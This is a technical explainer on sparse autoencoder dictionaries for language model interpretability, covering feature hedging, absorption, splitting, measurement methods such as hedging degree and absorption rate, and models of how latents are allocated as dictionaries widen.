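When the features are independent, the latent contains none of feature 2, and the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ includes some of it instead. Leaving feature 2 out would give a squared error of 1 on the 20% of inputs that contain it, an average of 0.20. Adding 0.2 of it to every reconstruction gives a squared error of 0.04 on the 80% of inputs without the feature and 0.64 on the rest, an average of 0.16. The offset works like a latent that is always on, so it includes a little of every feature that has no latent.

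In the hierarchical case, feature 2 never appears without feature 1, just as "Canada" never appears without "country". The latent's encoder and decoder now both contain feature 1 and a smaller component of feature 2. The previous section's formula for the best tilt, $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{12}/P_1$, also applies here. Feature 1 appears alone on 20% of inputs and with feature 2 on 5%, so the feature 2 component is 0.24 times as large as the feature 1 component. The tilt lowers the average error from 0.050 to 0.038.

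A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because feature 2 appears only on inputs where the latent is already firing. For example, adding "Canada" to the encoder direction of a "country" latent never makes it fire on an extra input. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the loss for every mixture of the two features. When feature 1 appears alone on 30% of inputs and with feature 2 on 10%, the best latent contains 0.3 parts of feature 2 to one part of feature 1, and an L1 coefficient of 0.1 hardly changes this ratio. If the two percentages are reversed, so that feature 1 usually appears with feature 2, the ratio rises to 0.85, which is close to an even mixture.

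The L1 penalty can keep the latent from mixing the features only when they are positively correlated without a hierarchy. In this case, feature 2 appears without feature 1 on 7.5% of inputs. A latent with some of feature 2 in its encoder tends to fire weakly on these inputs, and the penalty adds to the loss each time it does. The latent mixed the features at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but learned feature 1 alone at 0.1.

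When features are anti-correlated, the latent learns a negative component of feature 2, which cancels the excess that the offset adds. A negative component in the encoder can only make the latent fire less, so the sparsity penalty doesn't discourage it. This limits how much any sparsity penalty can improve a language model's dictionary, since parent-child pairs and pairs of concepts that rarely occur together are both common in text.

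The component has the same sign as the difference between the two percentages in the table, as the estimate in the previous section predicts. Its size is less predictable. In an earlier blog post on the same experiments, Chanin and colleagues report that the component was only slightly smaller with positive correlation than in the hierarchy, although the difference between the percentages was half as large.

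To check that width was the cause, Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second latent. It learned both features perfectly in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the weak penalty that had allowed mixing. For hierarchical features, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, which the next section covers.

The blog post also describes a larger test, with five latents and 20 features. Five of the features were uncorrelated, and each appeared on about 25% of inputs. The other 15 had random correlations, and each appeared on about 10%. The latents mainly learned the five common features, but they also contained components of all the others. These components became much larger when the rarer features appeared on 15% of inputs.

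### Squared error as the cause

As the previous section explained, some tilt always lowers the squared error, because the error it adds grows only with the square of the angle. The blog post also tests minimising the length of the error vector instead of its square. For a parent and child, a small tilt of $\theta$ then adds about $P_1\theta$ to the loss and removes about $P_{12}\theta$, so it raises the loss whenever the parent appears alone more often than with the child. With probabilities of 0.35 and 0.20, the loss is lowest exactly at the parent's direction, though the even mixture is a second, local minimum.

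Chanin and colleagues therefore tried training with the squared error first, to bring each latent near a feature, and then switching to the unsquared error. This "snap loss" removed the mixing from all the single-latent tests and returned the offset to zero, which supports their explanation. It failed when they made the 15 rarer features more frequent in the larger test, and when a parent never appeared without at least one of its 14 children. In dictionaries trained on a language model, it made no clear difference to reconstruction or SAEBench scores. Hedging in these dictionaries may be too strong for the method to undo or too weak for the scores to detect.

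Training may also fail to reach the calculated minimum loss. Plascencia notes that the exact optimum is known to merge two nested features, but none of the 200 autoencoders in that experiment merged any. Those autoencoders learned hardly any features at all, so they are weak evidence that merging is rare in dictionaries that train successfully.

### Measuring hedging without known features

To detect hedging in a language model's dictionary, Chanin and colleagues add latents to it after training and observe the old ones. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, that part should leave the old latent, so its decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. Their measure, hedging degree, takes five steps:

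1. Train a dictionary of $h$ latents on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy and add 64 latents with random starting directions.
3. Train the original and the extended copy on the same further 250 million tokens, so that extra training alone cannot explain a difference between them.
4. Scale all decoder directions to length one. For each old latent $i$, subtract its direction in the original from its direction in the copy. Call the difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$.
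5. Measure how much of $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ lies in the space spanned by the 64 new directions, and subtract how much lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions.

The average over all old latents is

$$H = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\rVert\Big)$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{rand}}$ project a vector onto the two spaces. Suppose an old latent points along $\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.25\,\mathbf{f}_2$, and after the extension it points along $\mathbf{f}_1$ while a new latent points along $\mathbf{f}_2$. The old latent's direction has changed by 0.24 along the new one. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, 64 random directions would typically capture a sixth of the change, or 0.04, so this latent adds about 0.20 to the sum.

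The measure uses decoder directions to distinguish hedging from absorption. When a new latent for a child feature absorbs part of the parent feature, the parent latent's encoder direction changes so that the latent does not activate on inputs that contain the child feature, but its decoder direction should stay the same.

Chanin and colleagues applied the measure to dictionaries trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b and checked the results on Llama-3.2-1b. The widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging degree was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider dictionaries. It kept falling as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536.

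Part of this fall probably comes from the measure itself. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only a tenth of a percent. If each new feature is strongly correlated with only a limited number of others, most latents in the large dictionary should change little, which lowers the average even if they still mix in many features that have no latent of their own. The measure detects only the mixing that 64 extra latents can undo. On a dictionary of 8,192 latents, it rose as more latents were added, until about 250 had been added.

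A value slightly above zero is not conclusive either. Activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others, and training is likely to concentrate both the new latents and any accidental changes in the old ones along the high-variance directions. Random directions don't reflect this pattern, so the baseline may be too low.

L0 had much less effect than width. In BatchTopK dictionaries with 8,192 latents and L0 between about 5 and 200, hedging degree increased only at very low L0, and only slightly. This is consistent with the damage from a low L0 described in the previous section. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* treats too low an L0 and too small a width as two forms of the same shortage, but adding latents relieves only the shortage of width. If a latent mixes features because too few latents can fire at once, adding 64 more under the same limit is unlikely to change it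 much.

The choice of layer also made little difference, but BatchTopK dictionaries had a higher hedging degree than those trained with an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty removes some mixing of positively correlated features, as it did with a single latent. But they also trained the BatchTopK dictionaries with a learning rate about four times as high, and the larger steps could have moved the old latents further.

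Two other tests in the blog post give mixed support. In the first, Chanin and colleagues grew a dictionary on Gemma-2-2b from 64 latents to 512, adding 64 at a time and training every size on the same 600 million tokens. Between 40% and 50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size. An imperfect baseline could not easily explain such a large gap. The share fell as the dictionary grew, however, and all these dictionaries had fewer latents than the activation vector has dimensions, so they were far narrower than the ones researchers use.

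The second test measured the length of the offset, which should shrink as the dictionary widens if the offset collects features that have no latent. The offset shrank until the dictionary had roughly 2,000 to 4,000 latents, then grew again as the dictionary widened to 131,000. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries, the offset generally shrank between 16,000 and one million latents, but it was also much shorter in dictionaries with a low L0. Chanin and colleagues could not confidently explain either pattern, so the offset's length is not a reliable sign of hedging.

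### A case study with one added latent

To see what hedging looks like in a real dictionary, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents with an L1 penalty on Gemma-2-2b, then added one more latent. They trained both the original and the enlarged dictionary on another 250 million tokens. The new latent fired most strongly on web page code that loads CSS stylesheets, which set a page's fonts, colours and layout.

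They then ranked the old latents by how much of the new direction each had lost. Latent 3094, which had lost the most, fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that specifies what a linked file is for. The file is often a stylesheet but can be something else, such as a manifest that describes an app.

The two latents therefore look like a parent and child. In the single-latent experiments, this relation caused hedging regardless of the penalty. Before the extension, the "rel" latent apparently added some of the stylesheet direction even when the linked file was a manifest.

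Chanin and colleagues chose this latent because it changed the most of the 8,192, so the example doesn't show how much a typical latent changes. Random drift is still an unlikely explanation, because two unrelated latents would be unlikely to form such a closely matched pair.

### Are real dictionaries narrower than the number of features?

Lack of width causes hedging in a real dictionary only if the language model has features without a latent. Chanin and colleagues think such features almost certainly exist. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same assumption in SynthSAEBench, where they recommend training 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features.

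Both papers rely on Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but their dictionary of 34 million latents included latents for only about 60% of them. The model presumably knows many equally obscure things, so the dictionary probably lacked latents for many of those too.

This is good evidence that features were missing, but weaker evidence that the dictionary was too narrow, because about 22 million of its latents were dead and it had room for the missing boroughs. These may have appeared too rarely in the training data for any latent to learn them. The model might also represent some boroughs as combinations of more general features, in which case they would not need their own latents. Hedging can occur whatever the reason a feature has no working latent, because the feature can still leak into other latents. But the remedy depends on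 the reason, since extra width doesn't help if the additional latents die.

Rough estimates of how much a model can store also suggest that there are more features than latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum discussion, cites theory and experiments in which the number of facts a model can store grows with the square of the number of dimensions in its activation vector. That number is not public for Claude 3 Sonnet, but the discussion's guesses of about 8,200 and 12,000 have squares of 67 million and 144 million, several times the roughly 12 million working latents in the largest dictionary. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the square leaves out an unknown constant and because a stored fact need not have its own direction.

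Geometrically, a language model has room for far more features than any dictionary has latents, though it may not use that room. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a billion random directions in a space about the size of Gemma-2-2b's would overlap no more than the features in their benchmark do, with an average overlap of about 0.15 between each direction and its closest neighbour. In 6,000 dimensions, that average would be below 0.1 even for ten trillion directions.

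The number of features may not be well defined. The research group EleutherAI points out that learned latents are not atomic, because a second autoencoder can break their directions down further, and that the choice of latents can be somewhat arbitrary. "Country" could count as one feature or as a bundle of narrower ones. Whether a dictionary has fewer latents than features would then depend on how finely one divides the concepts. Hedging degree avoids this problem because it compares the old latents with and without new ones beside them, which doesn't require counting features.

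## Why do wider dictionaries split and absorb features?

Adding latents reduces hedging because a feature with its own latent no longer shares one. But many of the new latents represent more specific versions of concepts that the narrower dictionary already covered. The table gives an example of each of the three main patterns.

| Pattern | Narrower dictionary | Wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | "starts with L" | "starts with upper-case L" and "starts with lower-case L" |
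| Composition | "red" and "triangle" | "red triangle" |
| Feature absorption | "starts with S" | "starts with S" except on the word "short", and "short" with the "starts with S" direction added |

A specific latent can reconstruct more of an activation vector by itself than a general one, so it improves the reconstruction or reduces the number of active latents needed. In a narrow dictionary, it would take the place of a latent that is useful on many more inputs. This disadvantage shrinks as the dictionary gets wider.

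### Splitting and composition

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a clear case of splitting in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents. Latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with an upper-case "L", and latent 7112 on tokens that start with a lower-case "l". To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split each time an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a low L0.

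They do not consider a split like this a problem for interpretation, because both latents are easy to identify and together they cover the whole concept. Someone studying spelling may want a single latent for the letter, while someone studying proper names may prefer a separate latent for its upper-case form.

Splitting makes a concept harder to remove, since all the pieces have to be found. When Karvonen and colleagues widened their dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most designs scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal. The drop persisted when they varied the number of latents removed, and they suspect that splitting or absorption caused it.

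*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates composition with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent them all, but each coloured shape then needs two active latents. With nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one. If colour and shape both have strength 1 and lie at right angles, the L1 penalty also falls, from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. But ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 latents instead of 20, so composition on a large scale requires a wide dictionary.

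Colour and shape can be independent in this example, whereas hedging and absorption usually need related features. Composition can also mislead people about the language model. Chanin and colleagues note in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder may learn a "red triangle" feature that the language model doesn't have. The line between composition and splitting is not sharp. If a language model has one feature for the letter "L" and another for capital letters, a latent for upper-case "L" combines the two, but it also splits the "L" feature.

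Geometry also limits what more specific latents can isolate. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when a group of ReLU latents can all fire together on exactly that set. Each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where they all fire is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points.

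For example, suppose a parent concept's inputs lie on a line from 0 to 10, and its child's inputs lie between 4 and 6, with a small gap on either side. Two latents, one firing above 3.9 and the other below 6.1, isolate the child because they fire together only on its inputs. No group of latents can isolate the rest of the parent this way, because the region where they all fire is convex, and a convex region that contains points near 0 and 10 must also contain the child. Splitting therefore cannot separate every pair of hierarchical concepts, however wide the dictionary is.

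### How absorption saves an active latent

Suppose a parent feature is present on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%, and the child never appears without the parent. Both have strength 1, and their directions $\mathbf{f}_p$ and $\mathbf{f}_c$ are at right angles. If each feature has a disentangled latent, both latents fire whenever the child is present. An absorbing dictionary represents these inputs with the child latent alone.

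| Input | Share of inputs | Disentangled: parent and child latents | Absorbing: parent and child latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 penalty | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The absorbing one does so with these directions:

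| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $\mathbf{f}_p - \mathbf{f}_c$ | $\mathbf{f}_p$ |
| Child latent | $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{f}_c$ | $(\mathbf{f}_p + \mathbf{f}_c)/\sqrt{2}$ |

When both features are present, the parent latent's pre-activation is $1 - 1 = 0$, so it stays off. The child latent's activation is $\sqrt{2}$, which scales its decoder direction to $\mathbf{f}_p + \mathbf{f}_c$, the whole input. The parent latent therefore fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature, although its decoder direction is still correct. The child latent fires on the right inputs, but its output includes the parent feature as well as the child.

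Chanin and colleagues produced this pattern by training an autoencoder with an L1 penalty and four latents on four features at right angles to each other. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder learned each one exactly. When the second feature appeared only with the first, the second feature's latent absorbed the first feature's direction, while the latents for the other two features remained correct.

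Training can reach this solution gradually. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent latent's encoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_p - \delta\,\mathbf{f}_c$, and the child latent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_c + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_p$, scaled to length one. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the L1 penalty on inputs with both features is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

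This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for a simpler version that does not fix the length of the decoder directions.

TopK and BatchTopK have no L1 penalty, but absorption can still reduce their reconstruction error by freeing an active latent for another feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained with $k = 2$ on 12 features. With the feature frequencies they chose, a disentangled code needs 2.14 active latents on average, while an absorbing code needs 1.90. Because $k$ was slightly too small for the disentangled code, the test does not show whether BatchTopK absorbs features when $k$ is large enough.

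Absorption can also be partial. A child latent adds the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so it cannot match a parent feature whose strength varies. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary around 1, the child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent direction and the parent latent supplied the rest. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent feature had strength 1, at 0.12 when it had strength 0.90, and not at all when it had strength 0.75.

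Absorption was weaker but still occurred when 5% of the child feature's appearances were without the parent. The parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features. Absorption therefore does not require a strict hierarchy, although a strict hierarchy makes it stronger.

### A "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues used first letters to look for absorption in a language model, because the correct answer is known for every token. Each prompt lists a few words with their first letters and ends with a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model must give. Gemma-2-2B does this well. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activation vectors at the new word and used the probe's direction as an estimate of the feature's direction.

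They then compared the probes with every Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No dictionary's latents matched the probes' average F1 score. The latents had high precision but low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. A later section covers intermediate L0 values.

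In one of the smaller dictionaries, which has an L0 of 59, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". Its F1 score for "starts with S" is 0.81. On "short", latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants of the word. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction.

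Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn to find out which one carried the information. Each time, they measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. When they repeated the test after removing the "S" direction from latent 1085's decoder direction, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "S" component of the "short" latent to spell the word.

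Someone who looked only at the texts that activate latent 6510 most strongly would have no reason to suspect the gap. Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about latents that people might use to detect bias or deception, where a missed case could matter and there may be no labelled examples to reveal it.

### How often absorption occurs

The absorption rate extends this test to every letter. Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents for a letter, including any that result from splitting. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents activate. For each word, they estimate the effect of removing each latent. They count a case of absorption if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the latent responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The rate is the number of cases divided by the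 number of correctly classified words that begin with the letter.

The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because the metric misses partial absorption, in which a main latent still fires weakly, and cases where several latents share the parent direction. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. After that, the model moves first-letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent at the word's position no longer affects the answer.

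SAEBench uses a revised measure that avoids these limits. It replaces the removal test with the amount of the probe direction $\mathbf{p}$ that each latent adds to the reconstruction. If $A$ is the total from the absorbing latents and $M$ the total from the main latents, the score for a word is

$$\frac{A}{A+M} \qquad \text{where} \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})$$

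and $M$ is the same sum over the main latents. The score is 1 if the main latents are silent and 0 if the word does not meet the criteria for absorption. In the earlier example of partial absorption, with the parent at strength 1, it would be 0.78. The drawback is that the measure no longer tests whether the model uses the absorbed direction.

Both measures show more absorption in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained with an L1 penalty on Qwen2 0.5B and with either an L1 penalty or TopK on Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. In SAEBench, absorption worsened in all seven designs as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, a possible remedy that a later section covers.

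Using one fewer active latent is more valuable when L0 is low, and a wide dictionary has more latents for specific child features. Absorption may be unusually common for first letters, because every word is a child of its first letter and many common words have their own latents.

Training also does not always reach the absorbing solution. Plascencia looked for merged latents, which would include a fully absorbing child latent, and found none, even when all 256 features belonged to parent-child pairs or in another 3,300 runs with a more common training method. But these autoencoders recovered hardly any features, and each child was present on only about one input in 1,000, so absorption would have helped very little.

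### Absorption and hedging compared

The previous section described how the same parent and child led to hedging when there was only one latent. The table compares the two problems, and its last three rows describe a parent-child pair.

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
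| Relation between the features | Parent and child, or close to it | Any correlation |
| Effect of more width | Gets worse | Gets better |
| Encoder of the parent latent | Negative component of the child | Positive component of the child |
| Decoder of the parent latent | Parent only | Positive component of the child |
| Decoder of the child latent | Child and parent | No child latent exists |

Narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging, as Chanin and colleagues point out in *Feature Hedging*.

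Some researchers use "absorption" for a different problem. For Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, it means that a parent direction replaces its children, as when one "fruit" latent stands in for "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$, and $k$ children are present at once. If every active latent costs $\lambda$, using one latent per child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using the parent latent alone costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. It is cheaper when

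$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With only one child present, using the parent latent never gives a lower loss, however large $\lambda$ is. Each token contains only one word starting with S, so the formula does not explain why the "starts with S" latent misses "short". Zhang and colleagues also describe hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, which the table above lists as a sign of absorption.

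### Can latents be divided further?

Researchers once hoped that a wide enough dictionary would contain the basic units of a language model's representations. To test whether latents are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first autoencoder had 49,152 latents and was trained on activations from GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each decoder direction.

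It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that represented scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". We would expect the last part from absorption, because "Einstein" is a child of "starts with E". It also broke a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

As a broader test, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the parts of a latent and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match in topic would often have been enough to identify the right one. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

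The parts closely resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary dictionary and retraining its encoder made its reconstructions only slightly worse. This supports the idea that wide dictionaries contain compositions of latents from narrower ones. It does not prove that the latents in narrower dictionaries are the true units, because the meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity and could itself learn compositions. Related features may also have similar directions in the language model, in which case a latent could share a component with others without being a composition.

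Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic units exist. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task. This works well for splitting, where a narrower dictionary may offer a useful "starts with L" latent and a wider one may separate upper and lower case. It works less well for absorption, because the gaps in a latent's coverage depend on which words have their own latents.

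## Where do extra latents go as a dictionary grows?

A wider dictionary can split concepts that a narrower one already covers, or it can cover new ones. Templeton and colleagues saw both in dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest, with about 1 million latents, had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, and the smallest had nothing similar nearby. Training therefore divides a limited number of latents among features, and most of what researchers know about that division comes from frequencies and error curves.

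### Frequent concepts get latents first

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They ran a short prompt about each concept through the model, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. To estimate how common a concept was, they searched text similar to the training data for its name.

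Common concepts nearly always had their own latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million working latents, this threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. A concept without its own latent can still appear in the reconstruction through a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

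*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports results that mostly fit this rule once group sizes are taken into account. Among latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 small that respond to only one token, 5.7% match the 1,000 most common tokens, and 66.5% match tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so out of 1,000 such latents, about 57 match the 1,000 most common tokens, 74 match each 1,000 tokens in the middle group, and 7 match each 1,000 rarer tokens. The frequency rule predicts this large drop among rare tokens. The most common tokens have slightly fewer latents per token than the middle group, perhaps because the model represents words like "the" mainly through their context.

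### How error falls with width and k

Also in 2024, Gao and colleagues measured what extra latents do for reconstruction. They trained TopK autoencoders of many widths on one layer of GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the error, scaled so that always guessing the average vector scores 1:

$$L(h,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017 \ln h - 0.042 \ln k \ln h} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

For a fixed $k$, the first term is a power law in the width $h$ with exponent $-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)$. The second term does not depend on width, so it is a floor that extra latents cannot lower. The formula gives these values:

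| | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| Width exponent | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Error with 32,768 latents | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Error with 1 million latents | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Error with 16 million latents | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Extra width reduces error more when more latents can fire (a larger $k$). The formula holds only when $k$ is far below $d$. With $k$ fixed at 32, larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and error fell more slowly as width increased. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar law for vectors that represent whole texts, with exponents between −0.12 and −0.18 that also became more negative as $k$ increased.

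Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor, and suggested that part of the activation vector might be unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. Their formula gives the remaining error but does not show which features the new latents represent.

### An allocation model

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat that question as a problem of dividing a budget. They adapted a model of how neural networks allocate capacity from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. Feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever the feature is present. This loss includes both reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Training should then find the allocation that minimises

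$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = h$$

The losses add up in this way only if each latent responds to one feature and different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features break these assumptions.

The simplest features are either off or on at strength 1. Such a feature costs 1 without a latent and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ with one, and a second latent brings no further benefit. The best allocation therefore gives one latent to each of the $h$ most frequent features. If frequency falls with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the loss that more latents could still remove is

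$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i>h} p_i \;\propto\; h^{-\alpha}$$

This reproduces the two 2024 findings that common concepts get latents first and that the error follows a power law. Every extra latent also captures a new feature.

### Features that can use many latents

Some features, such as the days of the week, vary along a curve or surface, called a manifold. To see how a dictionary represents such a feature, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius one. Each latent fired on its own arc, a pattern they call tiling, and the arcs became shorter as the number of latents grew. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the circle had dozens of them.

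Tiling helps because it lowers the L1 penalty. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild any point on the circle, but a point halfway between two of them needs both, with activations that add up to 1.41. The average sum over the circle is 1.27. With exact reconstruction, eight evenly spaced latents would lower the average to 1.05, and 24 would lower it to 1.01. The improvement is small, but it applies to many inputs when the feature is common.

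Suppose a manifold is present on 10% of inputs and its loss falls as $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of latents tiling it. The 101st latent lowers the average loss by about 0.00005. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a latent for a new on-off feature would lower the loss by as much only if the feature were present on at least one input in 20,000. For any rarer feature, using the latent to tile the manifold more finely would reduce the loss more.

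Michaud and colleagues then let every feature's loss fall as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent would be equally useful to every feature that already has some, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

The result depends on whether frequency falls faster with rank than loss falls with extra latents:

| | $\alpha < \beta$ | $\beta < \alpha$ |
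|---|---|---|
| Features with at least one latent | $\propto h$ | $\propto h^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Loss | $\propto h^{-\alpha}$ | $\propto h^{-\beta}$ |
| Share of latents on the most common feature | Shrinks towards zero | Stays fixed |

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, about 30% of the latents go to the most common feature however wide the dictionary becomes, and a dictionary ten times wider covers only 5.4 times as many features. The loss follows a power law in both columns, so we can't tell from a smooth error curve like GPT-4's whether the new latents represent new features.

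A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others on-off. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents tiled the manifold.

Such a small $\beta$ is possible for some shapes. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But all points on these spheres were the same distance from the origin, whereas real features also vary in strength. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling once a feature had about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest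 argument against the problem occurring in practice.

A likely reason is that these autoencoders use fixed thresholds. A latent with a threshold of 0.45 fires on a point at distance 0.5 from the origin only if the point lies within 26 degrees of the latent's direction, but it fires on a point at distance 2 up to 77 degrees away, so it cannot cover the same narrow arc at every distance. TopK selects latents by comparing them with one another, so moving a point farther from the origin changes the selection much less. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU designs, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

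The strength of the sparsity penalty also affects whether extra latents get used. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) fitted dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents to small networks whose task had a known, limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionaries grew, the number of features found levelled off with an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, but kept growing at 0.01.

### Tiling in language models

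Heavy tiling should leave many decoder directions almost parallel to a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues did not find this on a large scale in Gemma Scope dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined closely, all of these neighbours were dead. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters, so the dictionary may have begun to tile a manifold during training before the surplus latents died.

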